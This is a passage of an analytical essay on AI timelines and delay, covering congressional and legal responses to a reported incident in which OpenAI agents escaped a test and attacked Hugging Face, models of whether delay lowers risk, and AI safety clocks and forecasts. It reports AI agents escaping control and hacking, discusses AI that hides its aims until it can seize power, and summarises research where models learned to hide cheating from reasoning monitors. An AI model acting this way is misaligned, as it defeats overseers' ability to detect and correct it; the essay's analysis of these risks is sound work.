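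Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as a direct response to it. The bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, reports Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Developers would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and to report incidents within 15 days. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

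The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on overseeing frontier AI, grew out of a draft from June. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for another Senate effort, a bipartisan safety bill. Senators from both parties did question OpenAI about the attack in September, including Josh Hawley, who sent it 16 questions.

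By December Congress was considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. One, the MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

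The November elections may have mattered more to these bills than the attack did. Democrats won both houses, and 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and many of the voters who approved more than 40 local measures against data centres were probably thinking about electricity bills and water, which would have worried them even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

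The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seems not to have begun as a response to the attack, although the agency confirmed it only on 30 September. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The attack did influence what the FTC asked about, since its October subpoenas sought documents about security incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The investigation might not lead to the rules that safety advocates want, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors.

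The White House accord of 29 September shows the influence of the recent incidents more clearly. Six technology executives agreed with President Trump that their companies would monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the controls should also stop AI systems from hacking unintentionally. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Walker notes that companies were already doing similar things. It may still have some effect, since a White House task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

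California's lawsuit is easier to trace to the attack. The state is seeking fines and a court order changing how OpenAI works. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Days earlier, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other organisations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt AI development, as Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports. A court is unlikely to order that halt, but if it did, the delay would be far longer than any delay OpenAI chose for itself.

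So far the attack has probably delayed transformative AI by very little. By early December, OpenAI had lost some weeks of work on its most capable models, and Congress had passed none of the bills. The attack seems to have done more to reduce risk, because OpenAI now monitors many agents that it previously didn't. Some of this would have happened later anyway. Anthropic and Meta found in internal reviews that their own models had also escaped control, so another incident would probably have caused the same alarm within months, though by then the agents would have been more capable.

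### Can anyone rely on warning shots?

Some people expect AI to give enough warning before a catastrophe. Today's agents make visible mistakes, and less capable systems are likely to fail in smaller ways before more capable ones can fail in larger ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recorded much of their activity, which helped investigators reconstruct the attack. The public and Congress learned of the attack at the same time, and draft laws already existed, so it met several of Birkland's conditions. It also changed minds. Mowshowitz wrote in August that he still didn't think companies should stop on their own, but that he was much less confident of this than two weeks earlier.

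The opposing argument is that the most dangerous systems may give no useful warning. If an AI wanted to take power and understood that people would shut it down once they noticed, it would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Small accidents would then come mostly from systems that were careless or bad at hiding, and fixing those systems would reveal little about those that hide their aims well. Developers could make the problem worse by training away the visible bad behaviour and leaving its cause in place. This worry is more serious because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

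People also have to notice a warning and respond to it well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI didn't notice for weeks. Mowshowitz complained of "high level fire alarms and staggering incompetence across the board, without much coordination". Attention also moves on. By late November, many of the investigations members of Congress were promising concerned a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the list in Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. That scandal has strengthened support for tighter chip controls on China, which fit a race with China better than a joint slowdown. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump also opposes anything that might hold back the industry, which he considers vital to global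 competition.

Much of this disagreement is about whether repeated warnings make an adequate response more likely. If each of five warnings had an independent 20% chance of producing one, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. The chances aren't independent, however, and the true figure could be close to 20%. If the same president, race with China and commercial pressures block the first response, they will probably block the next four. People may also get used to incidents that do little harm.

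The evidence supports relying on warning shots for modest repairs, such as better monitoring and new reporting rules, but there is much less reason to expect one to produce a long international pause. Someone who wants such a pause should have a proposal ready before the next accident, because it will be too late to start writing one when Congress is looking for a bill to pass.

### Catastrophes that AI does not cause

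A nuclear war could delay transformative AI for much longer than any accident described so far. It could destroy chip plants, power stations and data centres, kill many of the people who know how to run them, and end the trade that connects these facilities. A war over Taiwan might do some of this damage without nuclear weapons.

Suppose a nuclear war destroyed 90% of the world's AI computing power and stopped all chip production and research for five years. At the growth rates used earlier, this would delay transformative AI by nearly six years, with only about ten months of that coming from the lost computing power. The real delay could be far longer, because growth probably wouldn't resume at its old rate in a ruined economy. If industrial civilisation never recovered, transformative AI might never arrive.

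A pandemic would have to be much worse than COVID-19 to cause a similar delay. OpenAI released GPT-3 during the first months of that pandemic, and revenue at the chipmaker TSMC grew by about 30% in 2020, partly because people working at home bought more electronics. Programmers can work remotely, but chip plants and power stations need people on site. A disease that killed a large share of those workers, or led them to refuse to come in, could stop production for years.

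Wars can also speed up technology, so whether a war moves the world further from transformative AI depends on what it destroys. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War, far faster than it would have in peacetime. A war that left the chip industry intact could lead governments to spend heavily on military AI and ignore objections about safety.

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could delay transformative AI, but it could also kill hundreds of millions of people. The delay would not make such a disaster good news, even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. The survivors might also handle AI worse, because they would have less money for safety research, and governments that had just fought a war would have more reason to want powerful weapons and to distrust each other.

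Near-disasters have sometimes improved cooperation. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. But neither country had attacked the other's cities. After a nuclear exchange, an agreement to limit AI training would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its remaining data centres.

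## Whether later arrival lowers the risk

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether it would be less dangerous if it came later. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to reduce the risk, and other things can go wrong in the meantime.

### What the time would be for

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wanted the time now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and he feared that its abilities would grow faster than people's understanding of it. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because he thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He warned that within 6 to 12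 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because he didn't think developers had a good use for the time. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to fix, so a month of research should now achieve more.

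Software companies also need time to repair the security flaws that AI agents can exploit, and a new regulator would need time to hire staff and design tests. Much of this work takes a fairly fixed amount of time. A regulator that needs two years to get started will be ready for AI that arrives in three years but not for AI that arrives in one. This argument for delay holds even if alignment research goes slowly.

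Nobody knows how much a one-year delay would reduce the risk. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, in which case one more year would help only a little. If alignment is easy, developers may solve it in time without a delay. A delay of a year or two is most valuable if developers would otherwise fail but would succeed with slightly more time.

### How a delay could make things worse

A careful developer that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less cooperative countries, or into military projects if governments exempt national security work. People might also decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more.

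*Planning for AGI and beyond*, written in 2023 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a different argument. AGI could come soon or late, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to far more powerful systems could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They expected that if AGI came early, developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be a smaller overhang of computing power, which would make a sudden jump less likely.

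Few people who worry about AI would object to a slow takeoff, but it is doubtful that reaching AGI earlier makes one more likely. In the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have bought all the computing power they could afford. They could then add computing power quickly just after inventing AGI, which is the kind of jump OpenAI wanted to avoid. Another reader noted that Altman later tried to raise money for chip production, which would add to the world's computing power. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't mainly acting on the argument for a slow takeoff, though it doesn't refute that argument.

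The prediction about coordination has also done poorly so far. The leading companies are in a close race, and none of OpenAI's rivals joined its September halt. Coordination hasn't been easy despite the early start, though it might have been even harder with a later one.

Even supporters of a long halt accept some of these dangers. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a moratorium on superintelligence that would end only if society decided to lift it. He acknowledged that many developers might build systems just below the forbidden level and be ready to race as soon as the ban ended. But he thought a long moratorium could become easier to maintain, because investors would stop betting on its end and people would get used to it.

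### Risks that build up and risks of a single step

The harm from waiting depends on the kind of risk the world faces in the meantime. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come from making a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, since every year in which hostile countries have nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. Creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Bostrom compared step risk to the risk of crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

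A delay always adds exposure to state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in its present condition. It reduces the step risk, the danger of the transition to transformative AI itself, only if people use the time to prepare for that transition.

Some state risks are tiny. Open Philanthropy's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* gives asteroids and supervolcanoes as examples of dangers that technological progress clearly reduces, but Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts all natural risks to humanity's long-term future at a combined 1 in 10,000 or so per century. Engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers pose much larger risks. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to roughly 9% per century, or a little under 0.1% a year. These figures are one philosopher's guesses, and advanced AI could raise the risks even before the transition, for example by helping more people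 make biological weapons.

If a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe never falls, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years is 63%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, therefore argues that stopping growth isn't necessarily safe. The world may already have the technology to destroy itself but not yet be rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would get it through this dangerous period sooner, because richer people would be willing to pay more for safety. Growth could improve humanity's long-term chances of survival even if it raised the risk for some years.

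This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less reason to hurry towards transformative AI. It depends on society spending more on safety as it gets richer, and developers in a race may not. Reaching a dangerous step sooner doesn't make it less dangerous, and it leaves less time to prepare.

### A model of a one-year delay

Suppose there is a 20% risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives on schedule. A one-year delay would allow extra work that cuts this to 19%, but the world would also face a 0.1% background risk during that year. The chance of avoiding both is 99.9% of 81%, so the delay lowers the total risk from 20% to about 19.1%.

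If the careful developers are the ones that slow down, the chance that a less careful developer reaches transformative AI first rises by 30 percentage points. That developer's AI would be 5 points riskier, so the risk at arrival rises by 30% of 5 points, or 1.5 points. The same year of delay now increases the total risk, to about 20.6%.

| | Risk at arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20% | 20% |
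| One-year delay, no change in who arrives first | 19% | 19.1% |
| One-year delay, careless developer 30 points more likely to arrive first | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| One-year delay, careless developer 30 points less likely to arrive first | 17.5% | 17.6% |

In general, let r₀ be the risk at arrival without the delay and r₁ the risk after it if the same developer still arrives first. Let b be the background risk during the delay, q the added chance that a less careful developer arrives first, and d the extra risk from that developer. The delay helps if

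(1 − b)(1 − r₁ − qd) > 1 − r₀

When b is small, this is roughly r₀ − r₁ > b + qd. The extra preparation must lower the risk by more than the background risk and the change of developer together raise it. In the example, the delay stops helping once it makes a careless developer about 18 percentage points more likely to reach transformative AI first. If developers rush to catch up after the delay, r₁ is higher and the delay helps less.

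The background risk matters little unless it is far higher than Ord's estimates. With no change in who arrives first, it would have to exceed 1.2% a year to cancel the benefit of delay. The disagreement is mostly about how much the extra time improves safety and who loses their lead. If Amodei is right and two years could, for example, halve the risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk would stay below 12% even with the same change in who arrives first. Someone who expects safety research to lower the risk by only one percentage point a year should worry much more about careless rivals. But as Buterin objected to Plan C, any developer can believe it is the careful one, so a company's own estimate of d deserves some suspicion.

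### People who would die in the meantime

The model counts only catastrophes. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

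Few people propose waiting forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. His basic formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
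| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

In the earlier example, waiting a year cuts the risk from 20% to 19%. That is a 5% reduction, which is too small to justify a delay under Bostrom's formula. But the formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to give them an average of 40 years to live, while the actual 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Waiting a year lowers expected remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,107 at the assumed death rate, but raises it to about 1,126 at the actual one. The simplification therefore makes short delays look worse than they are. It matters less for long delays, because today's young people would grow old during them.

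The answer changes even more if the aim is humanity's long-term survival. In Binder's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year raises the chance of a safe arrival by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the step risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, and the background risk stays at 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 46 years, when the step risk would be just under 2%. The gap between 46 years and no delay comes mostly from which losses each model includes, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't close it.

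In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns in his preface to the forum version that the paper leaves out important considerations, including analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's survival. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Bostrom's 97% as the risk the world should accept.

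### Why a late delay may be worth more

A year of delay probably reduces risk more after the dangerous system exists than before. Before it exists, researchers have to study weaker models and guess which lessons will still apply. Afterward, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months of this stage, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to wait at this stage for months or a few years, and in some of them it is also best to reach it sooner than developers otherwise would.

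Developers can also use time at this stage to gather evidence about whether to launch. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and its chance of failing each safety test equals its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. Without any improvements between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20% and one fail raises it to about 80%. A developer that responds to the results can launch a safe system quickly and keep working on a dangerous one, which is better than choosing a date in advance. However, a deceptive system might pass tests it should fail, which would make the results less informative than in the model.

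Christiano (2023), an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to posing a real danger. He also thought that slowing AI early would lead to faster progress later, which would cancel most of the benefit. Suppose holding AI back by a year now delays its arrival by only six months, because developers make up the other six later. The world gains a year of early research but loses six months of late research, so it is no better off if late research is worth twice as much per month.

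A late delay is valuable only if someone can carry it out. In Bostrom's preferred version, as in Plan C, the leading developer uses up its lead working on safety, but those leads are now short. Institutions also need time to prepare. If governments have to negotiate a treaty and design inspections first, slower progress before the last stage could make a long pause during that stage possible.

### Slowing the dangerous part

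A delay reduces risk most reliably when it slows dangerous work more than protective work. Suppose transformative AI is five years away and the research needed to make it safe will take six. A recession that slows both by a fifth means AI arrives in 6.25 years and the safety research finishes in 7.5. AI arrives later, but the gap between its arrival and the end of the safety research grows from 12 months to 15. A limit on training that delays AI by a year without slowing the safety research closes the gap.

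Christiano (2014) argues in *On progress and prosperity* that speeding up all progress brings benefits sooner but may have little effect on outcomes in the very long run. If all technologies arrive a year earlier in the same order, people face the same dangers with the same protections.

The alternative, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development", is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up technologies that protect against them. *Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea and describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. The first kind makes a dangerous technology safer, as better monitoring does for AI agents. The second defends against its effects, such as software that repairs security flaws before an attacker can use them. The third replaces it with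 something less risky, as a specialised medical AI might do for some uses of a general one.

Delays of the same length can therefore affect risk quite differently. During a halt to large training runs, safety researchers can still study existing models, but an overhang builds up. A chip shortage creates little overhang, but it also leaves safety researchers with less computing power. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that faster hardware is probably not something to celebrate, so a shortage may be one of the less harmful ways to slow down. A delay in public release could be among the worst, because outside researchers can't examine the new model while its developer keeps using it for AI research.

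It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds security flaws helps both the company repairing them and anyone who wants to break in. Who benefits more may depend on who gets it first, so a few weeks of early access for defenders could matter more than a long delay for everybody.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, when Amodei was his manager. Christiano thought researchers had to implement RLHF before they could work on harder problems, such as how people could judge answers they didn't understand. But a model that does what people want is easier to sell, and OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a rush of investment.

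Critics think RLHF did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion into AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano replied that simpler training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had used the simpler method, and Habryka took the result as a sign that a company couldn't build a good product without RLHF. The guess was plausible, but Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT also differed in other ways.

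They disagreed less about the total effect. Christiano estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT, while Habryka put the speed-up at 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that all his own work at OpenAI sped up AGI by a few days. In the earlier example, a year of delay lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, so one week lowers it by about 0.02 points and 16 weeks by about 0.3. If RLHF reduced the risk by more than that, it was worth the lost time, even if it was entirely responsible for ChatGPT. This comparison leaves out Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder.

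*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to two common excuses for speeding up AI: that somebody else would soon have done the same work, and that using up unexploited abilities now prevents surprises later. It warns that many small accelerations add up if every researcher reasons this way. That warning is sound, since fifty gains of two weeks each would add up to nearly two years. The paper is wrong, however, to claim that a small gain early in exponential growth can bring catastrophe much closer. If growth is exponential, being two weeks ahead today means reaching every later milestone two weeks early.

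Progress in safety can also be hard to distinguish from progress in ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed that score across many models. Many benchmarks followed it closely. For example, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report better "safety" after only training a larger model. Other benchmarks showed little connection with ability, including some that test whether users can trick a model into giving harmful answers. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

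These correlations don't prove that the safety research behind a benchmark speeds up AI, or that the benchmark measures something unimportant. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect. But if ordinary progress would have brought the improvement anyway, paying safety researchers to work on it does little to change whether protection comes before danger. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

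Later research on monitoring shows that safety work can make AI more dangerous. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks, and it caught much of the cheating. They then trained the second model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. At first it cheated less. With more training, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so a developer who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was solved.

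Ord told Wiblin that research which gives AI a big advantage by making its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. He hopes scientists will come to see it as shameful, as they do human cloning. But unreadable reasoning could help a company beat its rivals, which cloning a person wouldn't, so shame alone may not be enough. A rule that requires readable reasoning would make AI perform somewhat worse and might delay transformative AI by only a few weeks. It could still reduce the risk more than a year-long chip shortage, because it would preserve one of the few ways people can check what an AI is trying to do.

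## What clocks, forecasts and bond markets record

In September 2025 the business school IMD moved its AI Safety Clock four minutes closer to midnight. In the same half-year, many forecasters pushed their AGI dates later. Both could be right, because the clock is meant to measure danger and the forecasts estimate timing. Bond yields measure a third thing, yet people often treat all three as interchangeable signs of where the world is heading.

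### The AI Safety Clock

IMD created the clock to track the danger from "uncontrolled AGI", meaning AGI that acts without human oversight. Midnight is the point at which such a system could seriously harm humanity. In September 2024, IMD (2024) first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight, about halfway from its 11 p.m. starting point.

Researchers at the school's centre for digital and AI transformation set the clock. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, they follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combine this with expert opinion. They consider how well AI reasons, how independently it acts and how much it can do in the physical world, as well as laws and AI companies' safety policies. IMD doesn't explain how it turns all this into minutes, so an outsider can't work out how far a new model or law should move the clock.

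IMD (2025) gives the record for the clock's first year, and IMD (2026) adds the move of March 2026.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, stronger open models, military ties, lack of regulation |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, huge investment, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
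| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, widespread business use of agents, AI weapons, humanoid robots |
| March 2026 | 18 | A burst of new models, agents in mainstream software, military AI, US and European rules moving apart |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026. It had moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around August 2028. IMD rejects this use of the clock, which it presents as a signal of trends rather than a prediction of dates.

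The clock is also a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. It moved nine minutes in its first year and two in the next six months, less than half the earlier rate. Yet METR found that from October 2025 Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

IMD may also have counted some news twice. IMD (2024) attributed the December move partly to the deregulation expected from Donald Trump, who had just won the election, and to an agent that OpenAI planned to launch in January. In February, IMD cited Trump's deregulation again, now that it was happening, and the spread of agents from OpenAI and others. A second, smaller move would make sense if IMD had been unsure in December that these things would happen. But without a formula, nobody can check whether that is why the February move was smaller.

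In March 2026 IMD named some developments that could move the clock again, including AI models that coordinate with other AI systems. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, but by early September the clock had not moved. IMD has left as long as seven months between moves, so it may not have made a new assessment yet. Still, the clock gave people who relied on it that summer no sign of one of the year's most alarming incidents.

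### A clock that has moved back

IMD took the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has run since 1947. A board of experts sets the clock each year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates, according to ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026).

The Doomsday Clock has moved back eight times and forward 18 times since 1947, according to a count cited in Mawson's *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’* (2026). *A new era* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) reprints the lead article from December 1991, when the magazine moved the clock back from 10 minutes to midnight to 17, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. Sinclaire (2016) links that move to START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed that July. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers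 by 2001.

That record shows that the board can respond to good news, though it has not moved the clock away from midnight since 2010. In January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest to midnight so far and 12 times closer than in 1991. This doesn't mean that nuclear war had become 12 times more likely, because the clock moved partly in response to other dangers the board now considers, including climate change, biological threats and AI.

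A clock already close to midnight also has little room to move closer. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* points out that the Doomsday Clock used to move by minutes and now moves by seconds, and argues that constant warnings of catastrophe may dull people's sense of risk. IMD's clock has more room, but another year like its first would leave it at nine minutes to midnight, and it would soon have the same problem.

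### What a run in one direction means

All four of IMD's moves have been towards midnight, but the clock could still be accurate. A car's fuel gauge falls throughout a journey without being biased, because it measures how much fuel is left. If IMD's clock measures how capable AI is now and how much of the physical world it can affect, the clock should keep moving forward for as long as both increase.

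The run would be more suspicious if the clock measured the chance of an eventual catastrophe. By conservation of expected evidence, new models should then move the clock forward only if they are more worrying than IMD expected, and back if they are less so. If IMD's researchers kept underestimating how fast AI would improve, they would keep moving the clock forward.

Four moves are too few to establish this. If each move were equally likely to go either way, four forward moves in a row would have a 1 in 16 chance. But an unbiased clock can move forward most of the time if its rare moves back are large. Suppose each update has a 90% chance of moving the clock one minute forward and a 10% chance of moving it nine minutes back. The average move is zero, yet the chance of four forward moves is 66%. A single treaty on the scale of START I might cause the large move back.

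IMD may also give good news too little weight. Its March 2026 assessment mentions several encouraging developments, including enforcement of Europe's AI law, new safety standards for agents and a model whose outputs people can trace to its training data. The bad news may have outweighed them, but a method that relies on thousands of news feeds also probably picks up more bad news than good. Companies publicize new models, while attacks that never happen go unreported.

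Michael Wade, who directs the project, says that effective regulation could slow the clock or even reverse it. But IMD ends its March assessment by asking only whether the clock will stabilise or move closer. IMD could settle part of the doubt by stating in advance what would move the clock back, as it already does for some developments that would move it forward. It could say, for example, that a treaty with inspections of large data centres would move the clock back five minutes. If the clock then didn't move after such a treaty, readers would know that it could not be trusted to record good news.

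### Forecasts that moved later

Forecast dates for AGI have moved in both directions, even over short periods. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. One of its most popular questions is when a developer will announce the first "general AI system". To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test against human judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions on many subjects and write working programs.

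Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from around 2031 in early 2025 to around 2033 by the end of the year, although AI improved throughout. The time horizon METR measured for the best models more than doubled between August and November alone. By late July 2026, the median was October 2032. The forecast then put AGI a little over six years away, compared with about six years in early 2025, even though transformative AI might well have been coming closer during those 18 months.

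The date moved later partly because expectations in early 2025 were very high. The requirement to assemble a model car also matters, because a forecaster who was impressed by AI's programming in 2025 but disappointed by its robots could reasonably have chosen a later date. That change should not have reassured someone worried about AI that speeds up its own research, which needs no robots.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate programming by March 2027 and surpass humans at everything by the end of that year. Early in 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that the measurable predictions, such as benchmark scores and revenue, were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative ones were roughly on schedule.

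At 65% of the pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and automated programming become about 35, which moves that milestone from March 2027 to March 2028. The world was therefore behind one of the fastest well-known scenarios, which doesn't mean it was behind what most people expected. The calculation also assumes the pace stays at 65%. METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that, at least for the developer that may be furthest ahead.

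Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median forecast of 2028 when it appeared and moved that forecast later during 2025. After METR's report in November 2026, he wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Because he has moved his forecast in both directions, his warnings are more informative than those of someone who has only moved theirs earlier, though that doesn't make his latest date correct.

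Unlike a clock, a grade can also show a forecaster where the error was. If revenue is on schedule and benchmark scores are late, for example, the forecaster knows which part of the argument to revise. The group graded its own forecast here, so it may have marked it generously. But it published specific predictions before the results came in, so outsiders can repeat most of the grading, which they can't do for a clock's move from 20 minutes to 18.

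### When nobody has changed their mind

A forecast date can move without any new information about AI. Suppose 60 people forecast 2030 and 40 forecast 2036, so the median is 2030. Then a news story about disappointing AI products brings in 30 new forecasters, who all say 2036. Now 70 of the 130 forecasts are for 2036, so the median moves to 2036 even though none of the original forecasters has changed their answer.

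Something similar can happen on Metaculus, where about 1,900 people had answered the general AI question by July 2026. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the influence of people who have lost interest but also lets a wave of new or unusually active forecasters move the median. Following the same people over time would give a fairer comparison. Without that, readers can at least check whether the number of forecasters rose sharply when the median date moved.

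Definitions can have a similar effect. Metaculus has another question about "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot but must pass several tests, including beating an old video game. In late July 2026 its median was August 2028, four years earlier than the date for general AI. A journalist who quoted the 2032 date one month and the 2028 date the next could report a dramatic change that never happened. If a forecaster thinks no developer will bother to test a model on the video game, she may also choose a later date for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

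Experts also use the word AGI differently. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still gave a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He thought executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were premature in saying AGI had already arrived. Legg and these executives could agree on what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. If a survey replaced Legg with one of them, its average forecast date for AGI would move earlier without any advance in AI.

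Forecasts can also look more independent than they are. Mother Jones describes several influential people who became much more alarmed within a few weeks of November 2026, with METR's report as the most influential new evidence. It adds that the people most worried about AI form a small community. If ten of its members move their dates after reading the same report, those are ten reactions to one piece of evidence. The reactions are useful if each person checked the argument carefully, but Anthropic's redactions prevented most of them from checking the data.

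### Bond yields around model releases

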